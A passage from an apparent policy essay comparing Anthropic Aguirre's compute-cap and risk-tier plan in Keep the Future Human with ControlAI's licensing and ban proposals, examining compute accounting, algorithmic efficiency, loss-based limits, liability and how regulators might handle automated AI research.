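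In an Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23%. Models can do some research very well, so one failure to invent a training technique shouldn't reassure anyone for long.

It is less certain whether all this has made AI progress faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its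 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR had much better access and looked at a later period, so its estimate deserves more weight, but the factor of two is still uncertain.

If METR is right, the acceleration began while people were still directing the research, so a ban on fully autonomous research would not have prevented it.

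### A rule that would not halt present practice

The broad rule, that no found system may help develop another, would force the leading labs to give up their current way of working. ControlAI might accept that, since its plan aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. But the rule would also apply to a student who asked a chatbot to fix a small training script, and it would be extremely difficult to enforce at that scale. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay that discusses *A Narrow Path*, warns that individual researchers might find large improvements, so watching the top twenty labs would not be enough. It argues that stopping all AI research would mean controlling personal computers everywhere.

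Epoch's experiment shows how small such projects can be. ControlAI would require a licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, which by Aguirre's rough figures is about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre just under that limit could supply 3,000 chip-hours in little more than a day. The ban would still apply there, but regulators couldn't use the licensing system to find violations. Davidson's point about scale partly addresses this problem, since an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a big one, and big training runs are hard to hide.

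In 2024, scientists proposed a more modest limit, recounted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI "without explicit human approval and assistance". Labs could keep their coding models under this rule, but the paper notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. The Epoch test suggests that the person who approves a result must at least have checked the experiments behind it, because a manager who had read only Sol's write-up could have approved a nearly worthless method.

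Under IFP's proposal, governments would act only after automated research passed a danger threshold. They would then encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so its version of pacing would do little to prevent superintelligence.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, offers a simpler rule for people who want to slow self-improvement, though he doesn't want to slow it himself. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could use it that way. The frontier would still move whenever a rival used the best model to build a better one, although Howard says it would stand still by definition. The rule would do more to keep one company from pulling far ahead than to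 stop the frontier from moving.

The version of the ban that regulators could most plausibly apply now would forbid AI agents from directing frontier AI research on their own. People would have to choose which lines of research to pursue, check the important results, and authorise each large training run. Models could still write code, produce data and run the experiments that people had chosen. Labs would lose little at first, because agents are still poor at directing research. As agents improve, labs would lose more by complying and would be more tempted to approve agents' proposals without checking them. The rule would still allow the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. To stop that as well, a government would have to restrict work the labs already do every day.

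## The hard compute cap in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre's main proposed barrier to superintelligence is a limit on how much computation goes into an AI system and how fast the system runs, whether people or other AI systems designed it. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he sorts AI into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Developers may build systems in the first four under conditions that become stricter as the systems become more autonomous, general and intelligent. A model falls into RT-4 if it exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. Nobody may train or deploy an RT-4 system, however good the safety case, until an international agreement lifts the cap.

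Chapter 8 of Keep the Future Human applies the caps to every AI model output, so a system that only forecast the weather would be illegal above 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's table of tiers is less clear. It puts in RT-4 any model that "also" exceeds one of these limits, which could mean only an AGI from the tier below. Narrow systems could then use any amount of compute. The broader reading suits his purpose better, because under the narrower one inspectors would again have to measure capabilities to decide whether a model was an AGI before they could apply the cap.

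### Why Aguirre counts computation

A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The compute total also stays the same however well the model behaves.

Aguirre also favors capping compute because it depends on hardware. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border, but advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium. He accepts compute as a "very imperfect" proxy for risk because rival governments can check it, even though the cap will forbid some harmless large models and permit some dangerous small ones.

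Under Aguirre's plan, a standards body such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology would first write detailed rules for counting compute. Developers would then report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of each cap. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter. Later they would have to attach a cryptographically verified total to each output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also published counting guidelines, but Aguirre finds them less precise than his and thinks they leave out more of the compute.

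### What the two limits allow

An H100 chip supplies about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. A company training on those chips at full speed would reach the training limit of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It would take about 290 days if the chips did useful work 40% of the time.

These sums depend on what counts as one operation. Chips can work faster when they handle numbers less precisely, and Aguirre notes that the choice of precision can change a chip's measured speed by a factor of ten or more. He would standardise on 16-bit arithmetic and set conversion rates for other precisions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed. If the law ignored 8-bit operations, developers would switch to them.

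The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is very generous. Aguirre estimated that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed, so the limit would allow some 33,000 copies. His estimate for Llama 405B, a later model of similar ability, is a tenth of that, which would allow 330,000 copies. The true number may be far higher. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight for each token, so Llama's 405 billion weights would need about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s at seven tokens a second. The limit would then allow around 17 million copies.

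Newer models use much more compute because they reason at length before answering. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, which a competent person can solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that speed, o3 would need roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. The limit would therefore prevent a model from reasoning as much as o3 did on those puzzles while working much faster than people, until someone found a way to reason with less compute.

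### Counting the compute behind a model

Aguirre's accounting rules are meant to stop companies from evading the cap. If the cap counted only the final training run, a company could easily avoid it by training a large model, using it to teach a smaller one, and reporting only the smaller run.

Keep the Future Human first defines the compute causal graph of an AI model's output. The graph contains every digital computation whose result, had it been different, might have changed that output. This includes the inference that produced the output, the training of the model, and the preparation of the training data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the graph also includes the computation behind that model, and so on. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

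Training Compute is the total computation in the graph that produced a neural network. Output Compute is the total computation that produced a particular output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it. The Inference Compute Rate is the additional computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one. For a system running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the computers it runs on.

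Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on text written by two larger models, one of which took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the other 5 × 10^26. Both larger models are legal. The new model's Training Compute is the sum of all three runs, 1.11 × 10^27 FLOP, so it is illegal, even though its own run used only 1% of the cap. (The computation that produced the text would also count, and would push the total slightly higher.)

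The result changes if the two larger models were developed from the same base model. The causal graph is a set of computations, so each one should count once. Suppose a company trained a base model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and developed both teachers from it, using another 2 × 10^26 for the first and 10^26 for the second. The new model's total would be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.1, or 7.1 × 10^26, which would be legal, even though its teachers might be just as capable as those in the first example. A company could stay under the cap by building all its models from one base, whereas a company that used a competitor's model as a teacher would have to add the competitor's whole training run to its own.

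Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, is counted the same way, so the new version inherits the old one's total. Somebody who downloaded a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and spent an afternoon at home fine-tuning it on answers from a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would have made a prohibited AI, because the combined total exceeds the cap. The rule is consistent, since the new version does draw on both models. But a few thousand answers would add far less ability than 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, and the rule still counts all of the second model's compute.

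### Where a person's changes end the count

When Aguirre adds up the compute behind a model, he stops tracing back through its inputs where a person "has provided a significant change to the input". Without a stopping point, a company that trained on ordinary web pages would have to add the compute of every chatbot that wrote one. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If these came from separate training runs and text from all of them was on the web, a new model's total could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the cap, before its own training began.

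He doesn't define "significant". Moving a comma in a chatbot's draft wouldn't be enough, though rewriting the draft probably would. A data company could pay people to make small changes to millions of chatbot answers and then claim that the chatbots' compute no longer counted. In the example with two teachers, a successful claim would cut the new model's total from 1.11 × 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could check such a claim by training one small model on the original answers and another on the edited ones, and rejecting the edits as insignificant if both models learned much the same things.

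Human judgment also affects whether failed experiments count. If a person chooses which of several models to keep, the compute used to train the discarded ones does not count towards the total for the model that survives. Suppose a company trains 100 models with 10^25 FLOP each and keeps the best. If an employee chose it, its Training Compute is 10^25 FLOP, even if the employee only picked the highest score. If a program chose it, the other 99 runs count too, because they affected the result without human judgment, and the total is 10^27 FLOP.

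The exemption covers a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Counting every experiment would be unfair to careful developers, who run many small trials before a big one. But a rule that depends on who discarded a result will be harder to apply as AI takes over running experiments.

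### Whether a team of agents is one system

Aguirre intends the speed limit to cover an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", so a company can't escape it by dividing a large system into small agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each run at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Each is far below the limit if they work for 1,000 different customers, but if they combine their work into one answer, the computation producing that answer runs at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the limit.

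The causal graph gives a fairly clear answer for these two cases, but many real teams fall between them. Agents may work separately for a day and then read each other's notes, or edit the same program without exchanging messages. On Aguirre's conservative reading, any contact that could change an output connects them. That would also connect the agents of two rival companies negotiating a contract by email, though nobody would call them one system. A manager who read the agents' reports and wrote new instructions might break the connection by providing a significant change, but that phrase is also undefined.

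The speed limit has another gap because Aguirre averages computing speed over the time between outputs. A company could run a system at 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the limit, for an hour and then hold back the answer for nine more hours, which would bring the average down to the limit of 10^20. Inspectors could prevent this by measuring the computers' speed directly.

Aguirre's wording of the limit on total compute varies. His tier table refers to training, but chapter 8 caps the total compute "going into any AI model output", which includes inference. Two models trained with 6 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP would each comply with the table's limit of 10^27, but an answer they produced together would exceed the chapter's limit. The chapter's version also restricts how long a system can work on a single problem. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could work on one at the maximum permitted speed for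 about 58 days before it reached 10^27. This version is stronger and fits the plan's aim better, since it limits the total compute behind an answer however a developer divides it between training and inference.

### The largest training runs so far

When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no developer had trained a system with that much compute, and he thought a higher or lower number might prove justified. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would grow from 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to 10^27 around July 2026.

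The largest runs have kept roughly to this schedule. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closer to the cap. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts its training at almost 10^27 operations, more than fifty million times GPT-1's 1.8 × 10^19, which implies between about 9 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

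Astra is just under the cap by an ordinary count, but probably over it by Aguirre's, which includes inherited compute. It is no more than about 10^26 FLOP below the cap, so data from one earlier model of Grok-3's size would put it over. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing where OpenAI's training data came from, which is a good argument for the reporting that Aguirre wants.

Most estimates for other companies are less certain than this. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but calls the number speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model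 practises tasks and a program rewards good results.

Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, and guesses that a training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, and we count only each model's own training run, the cap would forbid the 2027 run but none of the Claude models already on sale. He also suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If it did, Aguirre would add the compute used for Mythos 5 to the total for Opus 4.8, however small Opus 4.8's own run was.

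Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for the cap, because a company that can advance the frontier with a tenth of the permitted compute is not restrained by it. Size alone has also been a poor guide to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite its record amount of training data, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other labs had found.

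### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The main objection to Aguirre's plan is that as algorithmic efficiency improves, developers can build stronger models under the same cap. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation.

In a note, Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, his cap would permit the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and almost 10^29 after five.

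Progress may now be faster than that. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. They compared the models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, on the same sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

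Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI was building bigger models, so it would be a mistake to conclude that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. If they had been improving 2.5 times a year and were now making seven years' gains in one, they would become several hundred times more efficient every year, which nobody has reported. If efficiency advanced at only twice its old pace, in line with METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, it would grow by a factor of 6.25 (2.5 squared) each year. The table shows how much compute a model trained at the 10^27 cap would have needed with the methods of the year the cap began.

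| Years after the cap begins | Efficiency rises 2.5 times a year | Efficiency rises 6.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^30 FLOP |

There are reasons to be cautious about the faster column. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR's jump has an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and increased the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

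If gw's explanation is right, the sevenfold figure is less alarming as a forecast, but research kept producing better methods during two years when OpenAI was not successfully training larger models. A legal limit on the size of training runs would still allow that research, so the explanation isn't reassuring about a cap.

Patel and Han measured efficiency more directly, on a much smaller scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they trained models using each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in total, or 1.9-fold a year, which is somewhat slower than Aguirre's figure of 2.5.

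The large share of gains that comes from data slightly helps Aguirre's proposal, because his count includes data preparation. When a developer uses an AI model to write or filter a dataset to improve it, some of the gain appears as extra Training Compute. A better collection of human writing would still add nothing to the count.

Small experiments may also underestimate progress at the frontier, because many new methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. This also favours a cap, because developers could not use any method that helped only above 10^27 FLOP. Davidson's question is whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, and he thinks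 the effect is probably too small to slow that process much.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

One response to the objection is to limit the result of pretraining rather than the compute it uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. If a new algorithm lowers the loss, a model reaches such a limit sooner, so efficiency gains do not weaken the limit. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

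But pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on capability against GPT-4o's 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

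Aguirre's cap does better here, because Training Compute includes every later stage of training. It is also harder to cheat, because a developer who wants to hide compute has to hide chips. A developer could cheat a perplexity limit by worsening a model's score without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but would have an infinitely bad score on ordinary text. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

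Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which they call overhang. If a limit stops labs from using better algorithms but not from discovering them, the discoveries accumulate. Someone may steal them, or a lab may use them all at once when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues still support limiting loss, because the benefit of the delay can outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress.

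Under a compute cap, developers can use a better algorithm as soon as they find it, so fewer unused algorithmic improvements would build up. Hardware would accumulate instead. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that growth continued under a cap and one country then withdrew from the agreement, it could almost immediately start a training run far above 10^27 FLOP, using the improved algorithms.

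### From training to inference

Developers can also get around a training limit by running models for longer on each problem. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's data that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI likewise found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning.

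Epoch AI's data don't separate the two causes, but one suggestive exception to the acceleration is WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI says this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

Aguirre's speed limit covers some of this shift. A developer can't make up for a smaller model by running it at unlimited speed, and if the law follows his chapter 8, the compute used for long reasoning also counts towards the total. This makes his plan more complete than the many proposals that limit only training. But the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to each system, so a company could legally run a million separate agents, each below the limit, as long as they didn't work together.

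Efficiency gains also weaken the speed limit, because a limit in FLOP/s would miss them. Aguirre's own estimates for GPT-4 and Llama 405B show a tenfold fall in the FLOP/s needed for similar performance. Bogaart and colleagues add that inference performance can improve much more than the hardware's raw FLOP/s would suggest, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure inference performance.

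### Lowering the cap

Aguirre first responds to the efficiency objection by saying that the caps are only starting points. In his example of how to introduce the caps, the US government begins by asking companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP. America, China and other chipmaking countries then negotiate an agreement and create an international agency. The agency can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seems safe, for instance because developers can offer provable guarantees.

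To keep up with gains of 2.5 times a year, the agency would have to cut the cap by 60% every year. After five years the cap would be about 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of what it took to train GPT-4. After seven and a half years it would reach 10^24, the limit that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed. If the agreement lasted 20 years, the period in ControlAI's plan, the cap would fall to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-1 in 2018. Progress may well slow before then, but a cap that must fall this quickly can't be part of a treaty that countries renegotiate every few years.

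A falling cap is also harder to enforce. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, together worth $5 million in 2025, could perform 10^25 operations in several months. By the fifth year, the agency would have to watch every cluster of that size. Aguirre notes that the cost of a given level of computing performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year, and he acknowledges that the system would eventually cover very small clusters and perhaps single chips.

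Each cut would also make some existing models illegal. At 10^26 FLOP, the cap would outlaw Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, unless the agency exempted models already in use. Aguirre warns that withdrawing a system is exceedingly difficult once people are using it. The agency would do better to cut the cap ahead of progress, before companies build products that depend on the larger models.

To decide how far to lower the compute cap, the agency would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, which companies have usually kept secret. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have now published would help. Loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, but if two models have similar losses and one was trained with a third of the compute, that is good evidence of a threefold gain in efficiency. The agency could use such comparisons as long as each company measured its models the same way from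 year to year.

The starting figure is already out of date. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, they would be about five times as efficient by December 2026, 21 months after Aguirre published it. A cap as strict as his was in March 2025 would now be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would rule out Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra but still allow most of the Claude models released in 2026, so one of the leading companies could continue much of its work.

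Aguirre concedes that the amount of computation might eventually become "largely irrelevant", and that governments would then need more detailed rules based on risk or capability. He values the cap mainly because it would give governments time to prepare. But the rules that replaced it would have to identify dangerous capabilities directly, as ControlAI's bans do, and regulators would need to know by then how to measure those capabilities.

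## What separates a banned model from a licensable one

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human sets a compute cap and regulates AI below it by capability, with permitted tiers, listed in the appendixes, that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. ControlAI instead uses compute to decide who needs a licence and capability to decide what to ban. One plan could therefore ban a model that the other would permit.

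### Aguirre's permitted tiers

Aguirre calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, handles tasks its developers never specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold doesn't. A system is strong in intelligence if it performs as well as human experts, either at its best tasks or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 reach this level, but GPT-4 does not.

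| Tier | Strong in | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | None | None |
| RT-1 | One | None | Depend on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three (AGI) | Get a national authority to approve a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus required safety features |

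For a model in RT-2, the safety case must show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Auditors also attack the model, both with and without access to its internal workings. The developer needs approval from the authorities wherever people can use the model.

An RT-3 system must also be secure, controllable, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use, and it must have a kill switch that nobody can remove. The kill switch requirement would in practice bar anyone from releasing an AGI's weights for download, because people could then run the model on their own machines without the switch. Aguirre makes no exception for open-weight models, and he wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

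Aguirre's examples put GPT-4 in RT-1, because it is strong only in generality. OpenAI could have trained it without registering it or asking permission, though it would have had to report the compute. Newer models rank much higher. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop, so the phrase "easily be made" probably covers most leading models of 2026. Those that also match experts across many fields are already in RT-3, which Aguirre wrote for a combination of strengths that only humans had at the time.

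The table of tiers requires guarantees later than chapter 8 of Keep the Future Human does. In the chapter, developers of the strongest licensable systems must give quantitative guarantees before development starts. In the table, they can begin training with an approved plan and don't have to give the guarantees until release. The model already exists by then, and Aguirre himself calls building a system first and judging its safety afterwards "a dangerous road".

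### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI would require a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, however weak it turned out to be. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing the model's risks, including how they would shut it down if the risk became unacceptable. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence that required them to track their hardware and check who their customers were.

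The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. It lets the regulator check whether a company has made the model significantly more capable, and approval is automatic if it hasn't. In the American version of the brief, ControlAI adds that applicants must declare what they will use the model for and in which sectors. Otherwise a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

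A compute threshold misses models that become powerful through better algorithms. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti therefore proposed a second trigger for licensing. Regulators would compare AI systems with remote workers and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed the compute threshold.

This test is hard to apply alongside ControlAI's ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Remote workers do many kinds of task, so an AI that outperformed them might need a licence or might be banned. The regulator would need two thresholds, with the higher one for the ban.

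### What a safety case can win

A licensing regulator judges each model on its merits, so a developer with better evidence has a better chance of approval. Aguirre's cap prohibits any model above it, whatever the evidence about that model. A company with a flawless safety case for a model of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would have to persuade governments to lift the cap for everyone.

This rigidity keeps some safe models illegal, but it also protects regulators from safety cases that are persuasive but wrong.

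Other proposals treat the top tier differently. *Taking control* would forbid development above a "moratorium threshold" but might let one highly secure international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), work above it. Whether a system is banned would then depend on who builds it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that relies on oversight above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine models, information security and company governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike a ban, such a pause could end if developers produced better evidence.

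### Whether Aguirre would ban AGI

Aguirre's text is inconsistent with his table on AGI. Chapter 8 of Keep the Future Human introduces his measures as a way to "implement and maintain prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence". In the next chapter, *Engineering the future*, he writes that the gate must remain closed to both. Yet under the table's rules, a developer may train and release an AGI in RT-3.

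Part of the conflict is over definitions. A system enters RT-3 by matching experts across a broad range of tasks, whereas Aguirre defines "full" AGI as matching or exceeding top experts at essentially everything. RT-3 could therefore be meant for general systems short of full AGI, which he wants to permit. But the table has no row for full AGI, so if a company could build full AGI with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it would belong in RT-3 and a regulator could approve it.

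On the most charitable reading, Aguirre expects every such application to fail. He wants licensing to prevent the development of "intrinsically unsafe systems", and a regulator who shared his view of full AGI would class it as one. This is a strong presumption against full AGI, but a developer could overcome it with enough evidence. His caption to the chapter's summary diagram describes the plan more accurately, as "avoiding full AGI and effectively prohibiting superintelligence".

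The table also gives the decision to the wrong body. Aguirre writes that people may later choose to build AGI they can control, but only with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after an inclusive global discussion. But in RT-3, the government with jurisdiction over the developer approves the safety plan for training. A government that wanted to win a race to AGI could approve its own country's project. Aguirre suggests that international agencies might one day review safety cases, and he should have required this for RT-3.

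### Deterring AGI through liability

Regulation may take years, so Aguirre would first change who pays for the harm AI does. American law usually makes a company pay only if it was at fault. Keep the Future Human would classify creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers activities such as transporting explosives. The developer would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. People who only used the system would be exempt.

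Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public. AGI would remain legal, but Aguirre hopes companies would see building it as a terrible business decision.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through one of several "safe harbours". It could get an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. For a small model, it would need only credible estimates of the compute.

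The size exemption is a mistake. Aguirre would set the threshold at least ten times below his caps, so at no more than 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^19 FLOP/s in use. A model below that threshold could escape strict liability no matter how autonomous and capable it was, and better algorithms will let developers build increasingly capable models that qualify for the exemption.

Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The threat to executives is limited too, because an executive who carefully followed industry standards would probably not be grossly negligent, and Aguirre would have groups of companies help write those standards.

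He accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and treats it mainly as a quick measure until regulation is ready. Miotti also sees a strong case for liability, but told the Future of Life Institute that incentives are not enough, because everybody already has an incentive not to go extinct and companies are building dangerous systems anyway.

### A ban that works like a licence

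ControlAI lists its rule against unbounded AI among its prohibitions, but a developer can satisfy it with a good safety case, so it is in effect a licensing condition. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which surveys plans for restricting AI, lists the "mandatory safety justifications" in *A Narrow Path* separately from the plan's prohibitions on dangerous capabilities.

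The rule covers more AI than any of ControlAI's licences, because it applies to AI of any size. But ControlAI gives no procedure for it. It is unclear whether a developer whose model is too small to need a training licence would have to send its safety case to the regulator or only produce it on request. For a larger model, the regulator could ask for the safety case along with the licence application.

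The rule also brings the two plans closer together on AGI. Under either plan, a developer could in principle get permission for a powerful general system by proving that it was safe enough, though neither Aguirre nor Miotti thinks anyone can do this yet. But ControlAI would also ban systems that surpass human intelligence, and a safety case couldn't lift that ban.

### Four models under both plans

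The table compares four imaginary models. It assumes that the compute figures include everything Aguirre would count, that each model is securely contained, and that none surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

| Model | Keep the Future Human | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow protein model, 10^24 FLOP | RT-1: no duties before training, perhaps a safety case before release | No training licence, but needs a safety case |
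| General assistant, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | RT-2, or RT-3 if it could easily act alone | Needs a training licence and a safety case |
| Autonomous AI research agent, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | RT-3: licensable | Banned |
| General model, 2 × 10^27 FLOP | RT-4: banned | Needs a training licence and a safety case |

Both plans are lenient towards the protein model. At a data centre just below ControlAI's licensing limit, training it would take about 116 days at full speed. To train it faster, a company would have to use a licensed data centre, which would check the company's identity. Aguirre would treat some narrow systems more strictly. He thinks an expert virology model, for example, should probably go in a higher tier. Miotti considers AlphaFold bounded, but warns that a more powerful version covering most of chemistry and biology could help someone develop new pathogens. Under ControlAI's plan, the safety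 case for such a model would therefore have to address biological weapons, and it wouldn't be enough to show that the model worked only on proteins.

The general assistant would be legal under both plans. Under Aguirre's, the developer's duties depend on how easily someone could turn the assistant into an agent. If doing so is hard, the developer only has to register before training. If it is easy and the assistant performs at expert level, the developer needs advance approval. ControlAI would require a training licence either way. A hospital that used the assistant to summarise patient records, without making it more capable, would get an application licence automatically. In America, the hospital would still need any approval that health regulators required.

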